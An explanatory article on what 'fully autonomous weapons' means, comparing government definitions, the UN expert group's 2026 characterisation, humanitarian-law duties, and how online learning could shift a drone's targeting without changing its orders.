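# Fully autonomous weapons: what the term means, whether any exist, and how to reason about them

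## What does "autonomous" mean when said of a weapon?

In the broad sense, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. Some governments reserve the phrase "fully autonomous weapon" for a machine that can exceed the limits people set for it, or that people cannot stop. The diplomatic term, "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS), can mean either, depending on the speaker. This is partly why, after more than a decade of discussion, governments still disagree about whether such weapons exist.

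An invented example shows what people do and what the machine does in an attack. A commander knows that an enemy armoured column is somewhere in a valley. She sends a drone carrying four small guided missiles, programmed to attack armoured vehicles within a 10-square-kilometre box for 40 minutes, but never within 200 metres of the village at the northern end. If the drone finds nothing, it flies home. These limits on target type, area, duration and conditions for firing make up its framework of use.

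| Step | What people settle | What the software computes in flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | The commander orders the mission and sets the framework of use | Nothing of consequence |
| Search | The edges of the box and the 40 minutes | The flight path and where to point the camera |
| Identification | Engineers train the recognition software and fix the score above which an object counts as an armoured vehicle | A score for each object in view |
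| Selection | Engineers write the order of priority, say nearest first | Which vehicle comes first under that order |
| Firing | The commander's conditions, such as the distance from the village | Whether the conditions hold now, and the moment of release |

The commander decided that armoured vehicles in that valley could be attacked that afternoon, engineers had decided months earlier what would count as an armoured vehicle, and the software used camera images to determine which vehicle to hit and when. No person decided to hit the third vehicle in the column at 14:23. Whoever launches such a weapon may be unable to tell in advance what it will hit, or where and when, as the news outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

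The mission itself is old. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists "area search and strike" among the standard jobs of military aircraft. A pilot flying that mission would go through the same steps in the same order. Autonomy changes who or what carries out the steps between launch and impact.

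Selecting a target and using force against it matter more than the other steps, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls them the weapon's critical functions. Definitions differ on what selection includes. The ICRC's 2016 definition includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking in "select", while the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft by government experts, lists identifying as a separate task. The critical functions were still under discussion in September 2025, when *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reported that delegations spent part of their last day on wording from the ICRC. The difference matters because if "select" leaves out detection, one may assume that a person has already found the target, and the definition then omits the hardest question about the drone, which is whether the object it has detected is a tank.

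According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, distinguished in September 2026 between a particular formation that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves and a class of targets within which the system determines which objects to attack. Naming only a class, such as armoured vehicles in the valley, does not exclude a weapon from the experts' description of LAWS.

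### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Suppose the commander had sent a remotely operated drone instead. An operator in a shelter would watch the video, pick the vehicle and press the trigger. Such a drone can contain a good deal of automation, such as holding its altitude without help, and still not be autonomous in any sense that people worry about. The French Ministry of Defence's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) includes definitions from the French military's doctrine centre, which gives the American Reaper as its example of remote operation. Under the centre's definition, such aircraft can have automatic flight commands and return to base automatically when the radio link fails.

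Simple automation is a fixed response to a trigger. In the opinion requested by the armed forces minister, France's Defence Ethics Committee gives the examples of a naval mine that detects a warship and a fuze that detonates a missile when it passes close to an aircraft. Each has one main sensor and one main reaction. A mine may wait for years and kill without anyone's approval, but it doesn't plan a search or compare possible targets.

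Autonomy in the robotics sense requires more. The committee describes a machine that operates independently of any other agent, human or device, by computing and then performing non-trivial actions in a changing environment, in compliance with a specification. The valley is such an environment. Vehicles move, smoke drifts across the camera, and a tractor looks like a troop carrier from some angles, so the drone has to keep revising its path and its scores. It does all this within a specification that its designers and users wrote, which is as important to the definition as the rest. Ukrainian doctrine makes similar distinctions. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet from a humanitarian organisation, quotes it as describing unmanned systems that perform tasks autonomously, remotely or in accordance with a pre-set plan.

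People have not agreed on exactly where automation ends and autonomy begins. The ICRC has written that no clear technical distinction exists, and Britain's defence ministry called the assessment "subjective and contextual". *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) disagrees that the line is unclear and borrows a test from computer science: a system is autonomous if it can change its own internal state (its configuration at a given moment, such as the values inside a neural network) without the direct intervention of another agent. A landmine fails this test because it is set off by someone stepping on it. Software can pass whether it follows hand-written rules or learns.

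Taken alone, the test is broad. A central-heating controller with a clock arguably changes state unprompted, so their definition relies mostly on its other conditions, such as pursuing a goal in a dynamic environment, to exclude simple devices. The robotics definition is similarly loose because of the word "non-trivial". But this looseness causes problems at the simplest level, among mines and fuzes, and the drone is well above that level. Under their test, a weapon can also be autonomous without learning anything, a point that readers who come to the subject through artificial intelligence tend to miss.

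### The philosopher's sense of the word

"Autonomous" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in philosophy an autonomous being is one that gives itself its own rules. The drone is not autonomous in this sense, because its rules of operation, the instructions (learned or written) by which it turns what it senses into action, came from people. It did not choose armoured vehicles as its targets, and it cannot conclude that the village deserves a wider margin or that the war is a mistake.

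The French Ministry of Defence's committee argues that what people call autonomy is a form of automation, that this automation runs on software, and that people wrote every rule in the software, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". It concludes that words such as "autonomous" and "intelligent" mislead when applied to weapons, and that writers should use "autonomy" only in the robotics sense. This is sound advice, but the quoted clause raises a difficulty. If people can write a rule that permits a machine to set other rules aside, the machine could depart from its instructions in one respect while following them in another, and it is not obvious which description is right.

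Much of the confusion about these weapons probably comes from mixing up the two senses. Someone hears that a drone is autonomous, pictures a machine with aims of its own, and either panics or replies, correctly, that no such machine exists. Both reactions are mostly about the imagined machine rather than the drone in the valley.

### Where the human stands

Military writers describe human involvement by a person's place relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Three versions of the drone show the usual terms.

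With a human *in* the loop, the drone finds a vehicle, sends a picture to an operator and fires only if the operator approves. With a human *on* the loop, the drone reports its target and fires after, say, ten seconds unless the operator stops it. With a human *out* of the loop, the drone fires without input from an operator, either because its designers gave it no communications link or because the enemy is jamming the link.

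The version with the human in the loop is not an autonomous weapon in the broad sense, since an operator intervenes before every attack. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is broader than most because it covers a weapon that can identify, select *or* attack targets without another agent's intervention, whereas the experts' draft joins these tasks with "and". A drone that finds targets alone and then waits for approval would therefore count as autonomous under their definition. The version with the human on the loop does count in the broad sense, because it fires unless the operator vetoes the attack. How effective the veto is depends on whether the link works, how many drones the operator is watching, and what anyone can learn from one image in ten seconds, none of which the label specifies.

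The commander is "out of the loop" only during the mission itself, since she chose the valley, the target type and the 40 minutes beforehand. Under French doctrine on what it calls semi-autonomous systems, a system whose link breaks unintentionally should keep strictly to the last framework it received, which may mean returning or going into stand-by. A drone can therefore be out of contact and still within its limits. Taddeo and Blanchard make the general point that autonomy removes the need for human intervention without making human control impossible.

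The draft by the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the term "loop". Its phrase could cover a decision at launch, a veto in flight, or both. Turkey told the experts in September 2026 that it did not read such language as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Why one scale of "levels" misleads

A weapon has many functions, and each can be autonomous to a different degree. This makes it hard to rank whole weapons on a single scale, such as the French doctrine centre's four grades: remotely operated, supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Imagine one drone that takes off, navigates without satellite signals, avoids power lines and lands by itself, but fires only when an operator picks the target. Imagine another that an operator steers by hand to a valley, where it selects a target and fires on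 its own. We can't say which is more autonomous without specifying the function we mean. If we mean the critical functions, only the second drone is an autonomous weapon, even though the first is more sophisticated. By 2018 the government experts had noted that different functions of one weapon could have different degrees of autonomy, and that a general threshold would be hard to set using technical criteria alone.

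A single scale also hides differences in kind. In the French grading, a "fully autonomous" machine differs from a "semi-autonomous" one in that it can modify its own programming and cannot be controlled or deactivated. Neither property is a greater degree of anything the drone in the valley has, and a machine could have one without the other. For example, a crude missile that nobody can recall cannot reprogram itself, and a learning system may have an excellent off switch. The labels also vary between institutions. According to the French text, the ICRC calls "autonomous" part of what French doctrine calls "semi-autonomous", and the difference matters for describing certain weapons already in service.

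### Geneva and the law of war

Most of the argument over these words takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive suffering or to strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 states parties, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). They decide by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want.

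In 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE), whose draft and chair were mentioned earlier. It can negotiate and recommend, but it cannot make law. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. According to the chair, in the transcript of the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, this took 30 days of formal meetings, and the Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the same preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Anews reported that in November the Review Conference gave the experts another two years and left open whether the instrument would be binding. A definition adopted through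 this process is one that every participating military power could accept.

All sides in Geneva agree that existing international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Three of its duties come up constantly. Persi Paoli and colleagues take the wording of these duties from the ICRC's study of customary law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out for wars between states.

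*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. This is difficult for the drone when a tractor resembles a troop carrier.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a bus stops beside a tank. Recognising the bus is easier than judging how much civilian harm would be excessive, because that judgement depends on the military value of destroying the tank at that moment, which cannot be determined from a camera image.

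*Precautions in attack* require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise harm to them. Such steps include keeping the 200-metre buffer around the village and checking that no market is scheduled for that afternoon.

Under the experts' draft, these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The commander may not be watching when the bus stops beside the tank, so she has to judge beforehand every attack that the drone might make in 40 minutes over 10 square kilometres. That judgement is more realistic when the area is smaller and the time shorter, so the draft calls for users to restrict target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that existing autonomous weapons generally operate where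 there are no civilians, and warns that the constraints are loosening. States that want a new treaty add that the people who wrote the present rules assumed human beings would make these judgements.

The discussion so far concerns a weapon that stays within the framework its commander gave it. Some official definitions reserve the term "fully autonomous weapon" for a narrower category. Some governments require one of two further features, and others require both. The first is that the weapon can change its own rules of operation, and so attack outside that framework. The second is that nobody can stop its attack once it has begun.

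## How do governments define a fully autonomous weapon?

Governments have never agreed on a definition, and the ones they have published cover different machines. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve definitions that states and international organisations issued between 2012 and 2020, and most of the wording in the table comes from there. The labels "broad" and "narrow" are not the governments' own.

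| Who and when | Sense | Operative words | What it turns on | Do such weapons exist, according to the same body? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Department of Defense, 2012, revised 2023 | Broad | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (2012) | Whether an operator intervenes after activation | Drafted with existing weapons in mind |
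| ICRC, 2016 | Broad | "Any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions" | Whether the machine itself selects and attacks | Yes, some |
| Norway, 2017 | Broad, with an exception | "search for, identify and attack targets" | No operator intervenes, and the limits on area and time are not tight | Not addressed; highly automatic weapons already in use fall outside |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Broad, with one narrow feature | "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention" | No intervention, preset target criteria and no way to stop the attack | Not addressed |
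| GGE on LAWS, draft of December 2025 | Broad | "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" | What the system can do | Not addressed |
| United Kingdom, 2016 and 2018 | Narrow | "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" | Whether the machine grasps what its commander wants | Said it had no plans to develop or acquire them |
| France, 2016 | Narrow | "a total absence of human supervision" | Whether any link to the chain of command remains | No |
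| China, 2018 | Narrow | "once started there is no way to terminate the device" | Five features, including this one and learning | Not addressed |
| Germany, 2020 | Narrow | "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment" | Whether people have any part in the decision to use it | Not addressed |
| French Defence Ethics Committee, 2021 | Narrow | Able to change its own rules of operation beyond its framework of use (paraphrase) | Whether it can leave the limits command set | Not addressed in the definition |

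The drone in the valley is an autonomous weapon under the definition in the first row, but not a fully autonomous weapon under the definition in the last row.

### Definitions that turn on the operator

The American definition is the oldest in the table. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 as part of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The new text replaces "human operator" with "operator". Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that this does not let one machine supervise another, because the department defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

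The American definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons with an override, so the version of the valley drone that gives its operator ten seconds to veto an attack qualifies, however well the veto works. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the GGE, explains that the department considered existing weapons before settling its definitions and did not base them on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. The department cared instead that people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets.

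The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous in American usage, depending on how it is fired, so inspecting it would not show which it is. Suppose its seeker can recognise tanks. If a soldier picks out one tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the soldier fires it to circle over an area until it finds a tank on its own, it is autonomous.

Even with wording this broad, American officials do not say plainly whether such weapons exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes LAWS in much the same terms and says that they are "not yet in widespread development", which is a much weaker claim than that nobody has one. It also says that, contrary to a common belief, US policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

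The ICRC deliberately made its definition broad enough to include some existing weapons. In the passage that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, it explains that this lets governments examine what makes those weapons legally and ethically acceptable, and which new developments should worry them. Norway used almost the same idea to describe "fully autonomous weapons systems". It told the GGE in 2017 that it had not settled on a legal definition of the term, but that it generally meant weapons that would search for, identify and attack targets, including people, without an operator intervening. It then excluded highly automatic weapons already in use, saying that they operate within very tight limits of space and time. Norway gave no figures, so it is hard to say whether 10 square kilometres and 40 minutes would be tight enough to exempt the drone.

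Switzerland's definition is wider than any of these. It covers any weapon that can partly or fully replace a person in tasks that involve using force and are governed by international humanitarian law. This might well include a drone that finds a tank and then waits for an operator's approval, which the American definition excludes.

### Definitions that require something more

In its 2016 paper for the GGE, the British government described a fully autonomous system as one that understands what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why". Such a machine would take or abort actions on its own to bring about the result the commander wanted. Suppose a commander wants an armoured column stopped before it reaches a bridge. A drone that carries out her order hits armoured vehicles. The machine Britain described might work out that blocking the road would do just as well, or that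 a vehicle with a broken track no longer matters. The definition clearly distinguishes the two machines, but Taddeo and Blanchard say that AI systems lack the cognitive capabilities it requires and are very unlikely to gain them.

A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence found the British definition out of step with those of Britain's partners, because it depended on whether the system understood intentions rather than on whether a human intervened. Britain later adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system without withdrawing its own. NATO's system pursues its goals "within defined parameters", whereas a fully autonomous weapon, as defined in the British paper of 2016, would do more than follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters. In December 2023 another Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government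 declined.

France has moved from one narrow definition to another. Its 2016 paper describes LAWS as future systems with no communication or control link to the military chain of command, able to move, choose a target and fire without human validation. It adds that they would "most likely" be able to learn, since nobody could program every scenario in advance, and that they could select targets independently of the criteria their programmers had set. Taddeo and Blanchard fairly count France among the states that stress learning, but the paper presents learning as a prediction about how engineers would have to build these weapons. Its condition is the absence of a communication or control link, which a valley drone built without a radio would seem to meet. France also said that no LAWS existed, so it presumably had in mind a much more capable machine than its condition required.

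In April 2019 France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said the country would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control. Two years later the Defence Ethics Committee, whose opinion she had requested, used a different test. It reserved the term lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) for a weapon whose programming allows it to change its own rules of operation, especially those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use, and to act without any assessment of the situation by command. It introduced a new term, partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS), for a weapon that performs critical functions within limits set by command. The committee advised France to renounce LAWS and to allow PALWS under certain conditions.

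The valley drone is a PALWS. It selects and attacks tanks without human supervision, but only inside the box, for 40 minutes, and away from the village. A French minister could therefore renounce fully autonomous weapons and order the drone without contradicting herself, while an American official would call the same drone an autonomous weapon.

China's list has the most conditions. Its 2018 paper for the GGE names five basic characteristics:

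- lethality, meaning a sufficient payload and lethal means;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire process of executing a task;
- impossibility of termination once someone has started the device;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that the device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its functions in ways that exceed human expectations.

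The drone is lethal and, once launched, autonomous, so it has the first two features. If the commander can call it back, it lacks the third. It avoids the village, so it lacks the fourth, and its software doesn't change during flight, so it lacks the fifth. In 2022 China used the same five features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and defined "acceptable" ones as those that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Critics of the list question whether a general would want any weapon that had all five features.

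China's People's Liberation Army had already used a much wider description in 2011, when it wrote of a weapon that uses AI "to automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". That would easily include the drone. Taddeo and Blanchard quote both versions, and the contrast suggests that the Chinese state has one working description for soldiers and another for diplomats, although the two were written seven years apart and for different audiences.

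The Dutch definition has features of both camps. It goes back to a 2015 report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and the other on international law. The report defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a human decides to deploy it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". The predefined criteria put this definition in the broad category, because a weapon that keeps to them stays within its framework of use. But the impossibility of stopping the attack is also one of the features China uses to define the weapons it considers unacceptable. If the drone had an override, it would no longer meet the Dutch definition, though it would still meet the American one.

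Germany's 2020 wording is narrow in a different way. If a commander decides to send a drone into a valley, the human factor is present and the drone is not a LAWS. Read literally, the definition seems to cover only a weapon that launches itself without anyone deciding to use it. Germany added that AI and autonomy are integral elements of LAWS but that armed forces can also use both in full compliance with international law. The narrow wording was probably meant to keep such uses outside the definition. By the GGE's final session, in 2026, the German delegation was arguing that a characterisation of LAWS should be broad rather than too narrow.

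### What the comparison of twelve definitions found

Four subjects recur in the twelve definitions: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of deploying the weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard found that governments treat them very unevenly. Only France and China mention learning or adaptation. Canada, Israel, Germany and Britain don't state a purpose. Israel's entry is more a warning about vocabulary than a definition. Its delegation told the GGE that people always make the decisions and that nobody should describe a weapon as "deciding" anything.

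Critics mainly complain that official promises lose their meaning when nobody knows what they cover. By August 2020, 30 states had reportedly endorsed a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it would cover. China supported banning the use of LAWS but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover less autonomous weapons. Britain said that it had "no plans to develop or acquire such weapons", and the campaign group Article 36 replied that this could look progressive without limiting Britain's weapons programme in any way. Given the definition in the Norwegian paper, a British minister and a Norwegian one could both deny having fully autonomous weapons, but the Norwegian would be ruling out far more.

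Taddeo and Blanchard propose their own definition, which they call value-neutral. Besides the test of internal states, they write that an autonomous weapon "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules", the rules by which it passes from one state to the next. The word "may" makes this ability optional, whereas the French committee's definition depends on it. They still want definitions to mention adaptation, and they criticise even the American and ICRC texts for omitting it, because a weapon that adapts is harder to predict and harder to hold anyone responsible for.

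It is doubtful that any definition can be neutral. The UN's disarmament research institute expected supporters and opponents of these weapons to look for definitions that served their interests. One proposed definition joins identifying, selecting and attacking with "or", so it covers a drone that finds targets for an operator to approve. The "or" may be the better choice, but a government about to buy such a drone would not regard it as neutral.

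### The characterisation that states accepted in 2026

The GGE calls its wording a characterisation and has changed it repeatedly. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's post on the Lieber Institute's military law blog, recounts that the Group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and put it back in December. Sari thinks the word should be dropped again, because people and machines share the identification in every such weapon. For example, engineers build the profile of a tank months before the drone compares anything with it. He would define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets, with identification understood as part of selection.

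The word "lethal" caused as much trouble. In September 2025 the chair tried defining it as "the capacity to cause death to a person", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By the end of that week he had fallen back on saying that non-lethal use does not exclude a system from the characterisation. That solution is in the December draft, to which the Group had agreed only provisionally.

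UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of 5 June, a draft final report circulated on 7 July, more suggestions from the chair on 31 August, on the characterisation alone, and a revised draft of 3 September. The characterisation had by then become paragraph 25. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the characterisation or reduce its scope. States reached agreement on Saturday 5 September, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but the official date of adoption is Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". The text was not yet public when AFP reported the agreement.

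Hours before adoption, the chair read a statement into the record on how delegations should understand paragraph 25. The right-hand column of the next table relies on that statement as it appears in an automatic United Nations transcript.

| Point | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Paragraph 25, as explained on 4 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes a system a LAWS | It "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | It "is capable of" doing so; the purpose of its design and its primary function are irrelevant |
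| Targets that people set in advance | A human who sets the target's parameters does not thereby exclude the system | Setting a class of targets does not exclude it; a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves is a separate case |
| Use that kills nobody | Does not exclude the system | A matter of the system's effects, for delegations to read together with the opening sentence |

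The emphasis on capability settled a dispute over whether the paragraph should refer to what a system's makers had designed it to do. Some delegations wanted this, but Ireland objected that it would create a loophole. A manufacturer could then sell a drone designed for attacks that an operator approves, include a setting that skips the approval, and say that the drone was not a LAWS. The chair recorded that the Group had considered such proposals but had not adopted them.

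The passage about a specific group of targets was harder to settle. Sari reads the June draft as already excluding weapons that engage targets people have selected beforehand. He wanted states to keep that boundary because the law requires attackers to verify the particular object they are about to hit. Others thought the exclusion was too broad. Suppose scouts report six armoured vehicles beside a barn, and a commander sends a drone against the group without marking each vehicle. On the chair's reading, the six are a particular formation that people have identified. Bangladesh asked for the wording "a group of specific targets", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so that a person would have to identify each vehicle. Ireland pointed out that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther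 the weapon flies. After half an hour, two of the six may have left and a fuel lorry from the village may have taken their place. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Panama, Ireland, Nigeria and New Zealand expressed some sympathy for the idea.

The chair's two explanations are hard to reconcile. If only capability matters, the drone is a LAWS whatever the commander tells it to attack, because it can always choose targets within a class. But if the drone falls outside the characterisation when she picks out a formation, its status depends on her order. The chair told delegations to read the sentences "together and consistently", which leaves whoever applies them to resolve the conflict.

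South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. Panama had already objected to such proposals because, it said, "lethal" has no basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. New Zealand was also wary, and said that if the word was included, the Group should make clear that it refers to what a weapon can do, since an individual use may kill nobody. The chair's statement that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement" is close to New Zealand's request.

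Other parts of the report lost more content than the characterisation did. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Under the December draft, states were to take its prohibitions into account in "design, development, and use" and had to comply with international law generally. The draft also mentioned ethical considerations. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report does not mention design, development or ethics, and covers only international humanitarian law. Requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable were absent in December, had appeared by June, and were gone by September.

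Britain and China, which both use narrow definitions, welcomed the adopted report at a United Nations meeting soon afterwards. Neither had to give up its definition, because the chair called paragraph 25 a working characterisation and its last subparagraph leaves room for future understandings. Turkey stated for the record that it regarded the wording as descriptive and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

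France and China define a fully autonomous weapon by features that the GGE on LAWS draft covers in its measures for keeping human judgement and control. The December text says states should ensure that a LAWS cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", and that people can deactivate the weapon in time or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Under this draft, a weapon that changes its own mission parameters, or that nobody can switch off, is still a LAWS, but its owner has failed to take these precautions. A provision on mission parameters was still under discussion on the last day, when Turkey said it understood the text to allow a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

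## What would it mean for a weapon to change its own rules of operation?

Engineers call the rule that connects what a machine senses to what it does a "policy". The valley drone's policy takes in camera images, the drone's position, the time and the commander's order, and produces an action, such as turning left, waiting or releasing a missile. This can be written as action = π(*h*, *θ*), where *h* is the history of everything the drone has received on this mission, including its orders, and *θ* is the set of numbers stored in its software, including the score above which an object counts as an armoured vehicle. The framework of use is separate from the policy and consists of the actions that the commander permits in each circumstance. The drone stays within the framework as long as its policy never produces an action outside that set.

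The phrase "changing its own rules" could describe four different events in flight.

| Change | In the valley | Policy | Framework of use | Does the French committee's definition of LAWS cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target | The drone hits the third vehicle because trees hide the first two | Same | Same | No |
| Replanning | Smoke covers the road, so the drone circles round and attacks from the east | Same | Same | No |
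| Online learning | The software adjusts its stored numbers and now accepts objects that it would have rejected at launch | Changed | Same on paper | Unclear |
| Altering the framework | The column drives out of the box, and the software redraws the box to follow it | Same or changed | Changed | Yes, if people programmed the drone to be able to do this and command plays no part |

When the drone chooses a target or replans, its rules don't change. It acts differently because the valley looks different, and given the same images in the same order, it would fly the same route and hit the same vehicle. The French Ministry of Defence's ethics committee explicitly lets command assign these tasks to a PALWS, its term for a weapon that stays within limits set by command. Replanning can still surprise a commander who expected the drone to come from the west, so surprise alone is poor evidence that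 a weapon has changed its rules.

France most clearly wants to exclude weapons that alter the framework. In August 2019 its diplomats told the CCW that LAWS should mean systems able to define or alter the framework of their mission without human validation, and to use lethal force without any human control or oversight. But flying beyond the original box does not always alter the framework. If the commander's order lets the drone follow the column for up to a kilometre past the edge, crossing the edge is one of the actions she permitted. A second drone, whose software extends the box without such permission, could fly the same path and hit the same tank, but it would have left its framework. An observer would need to see the order to tell the two drones apart.

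The committee also said that one PALWS should not be able to give another a mission outside the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated it first. Otherwise, a system that could not change its own limits could still change another system's limits.

### How learning can change an attack without changing the order

Engineers usually train and test recognition software, then freeze its parameters before anyone uses it. With online learning, the parameters keep changing during use.

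Suppose an army sends a fleet of drones to attack only tanks in a district that contains 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tanks. The fleet carries enough missiles for every vehicle whose tank-recognition score passes a threshold. At launch, the software recognises 80% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for tanks. Whenever a vehicle it passed over turns out to have been a tank, for example because it fires its gun, the software lowers the threshold slightly. It gets no feedback when a vehicle it destroyed was not a tank, so nothing raises the threshold again. After a while it recognises 95% of the tanks and mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for them. The table compares the results for the same 1,000 vehicles at the two thresholds.

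| | Threshold at launch | Threshold after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks hit, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Other vehicles hit, out of 980 | about 10 | 49 |
| Share of hits that are tanks | about 62% | about 28% |

A lower threshold makes the software accept more vehicles of every kind as targets, so it hits more lorries as well as more tanks. The 5% error rate applies to 980 vehicles, while the gain in detection applies to only 20. The fleet therefore hits three more tanks and 39 more of the other vehicles, or 13 for each extra tank. Even the original figures would be hard to defend if the other vehicles were civilian, but the commander could at least have known them when she gave the order, whereas nobody in the chain of command approved the new ones.

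The order is still "tanks only". The drones are inside the district and on schedule, and an officer who checked the mission file would find all the commander's limits unchanged.

This can happen because only some of the limits in a framework of use can be checked without the software that recognises targets. A clock measures the 40 minutes, and a position fix shows whether the drone is inside the box, but only the recognition software on board separates tanks from lorries. In practice, "tank" in the order therefore means any object that scores above the software's threshold, and the set of objects it covers changes when learning moves that threshold.

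Locking the threshold would not be enough. Suppose engineers fix it at 0.9 and let the software adjust only how it computes scores. A tractor that scored 0.6 at launch may score 0.92 an hour later and pass the same threshold. Engineers would have to limit the results instead, perhaps by requiring the software to recognise a stored set of test images, with an acceptable error rate, before each update takes effect. This test helps only to the extent that the stored images resemble what the weapon sees in the district.

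A frozen policy can do the same damage, though. If the army moves its fleet to a region where farmers drive tracked harvesters, the error rate might rise from 1% to 5% without any change in the stored numbers. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the performance of machine-learning models degrades unpredictably and without warning outside the conditions they were trained on. Online learning is partly a remedy, since the French committee says it is meant to adapt a system to each environment or situation. The commander may therefore have to choose between a policy that doesn't suit the place and one that nobody has tested.

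The drone that learns in flight is riskier, however, because engineers can find out much less about it. They can test the frozen drone on pictures of harvesters before the mission, and run it again afterwards on the recorded images to see why it fired. If a drone has learned in flight, nobody examined beforehand the policy it was using when it fired, and investigators can reconstruct that policy only if the drone logged every update.

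### Does the French definition cover online learning?

The committee's wording supports more than one answer. According to its summary, a weapon is a LAWS because people have programmed it to be able to change its rules, and it is likely to depart from the original framework as a result. The fleet that lowers its own threshold would qualify, at least if its designers built in the learning and command makes no assessment before each attack.

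The formal definition instead refers to a weapon that can change its rules "beyond a determined framework of use", which suggests that a weapon may change its rules inside the framework and remain a PALWS. The answer then depends on what the framework includes. In one passage, the committee mentions only the "space-time framework of the mission", which the fleet stays within. The committee's guideline on setting a framework adds the target, constraints and rules of engagement. A fleet that hits 49 other vehicles under a "tanks only" order has arguably left this broader framework.

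France's earlier definitions have the same ambiguity. The military's doctrine centre described a system "modifying its own programming", while the diplomats described one altering the mission framework. The committee calls the two definitions very similar, which is true if one imagines a machine that does both. The fleet fits the doctrine centre's definition fairly well, but it does not fit the diplomats' if the framework is only the content of the order.

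The committee did not intend to rule out all learning in flight. In one guideline, it recommends that people clearly specify the conditions under which continuous machine learning during a mission can be used "for on-line computation of new tasks". This goes further than adjusting a threshold, because a new task is one the weapon was not doing at launch. The guideline does not name the conditions, but the committee discusses risks that they would have to address. It writes that without control over what a system learns, learning could produce unwanted behaviour outside the intended framework of use. The correlations that such software finds mostly mean nothing to people, so its results can be hard to explain. A weapon that gains abilities after delivery may also be able to do things that its commanders never planned for and its operators never trained for.

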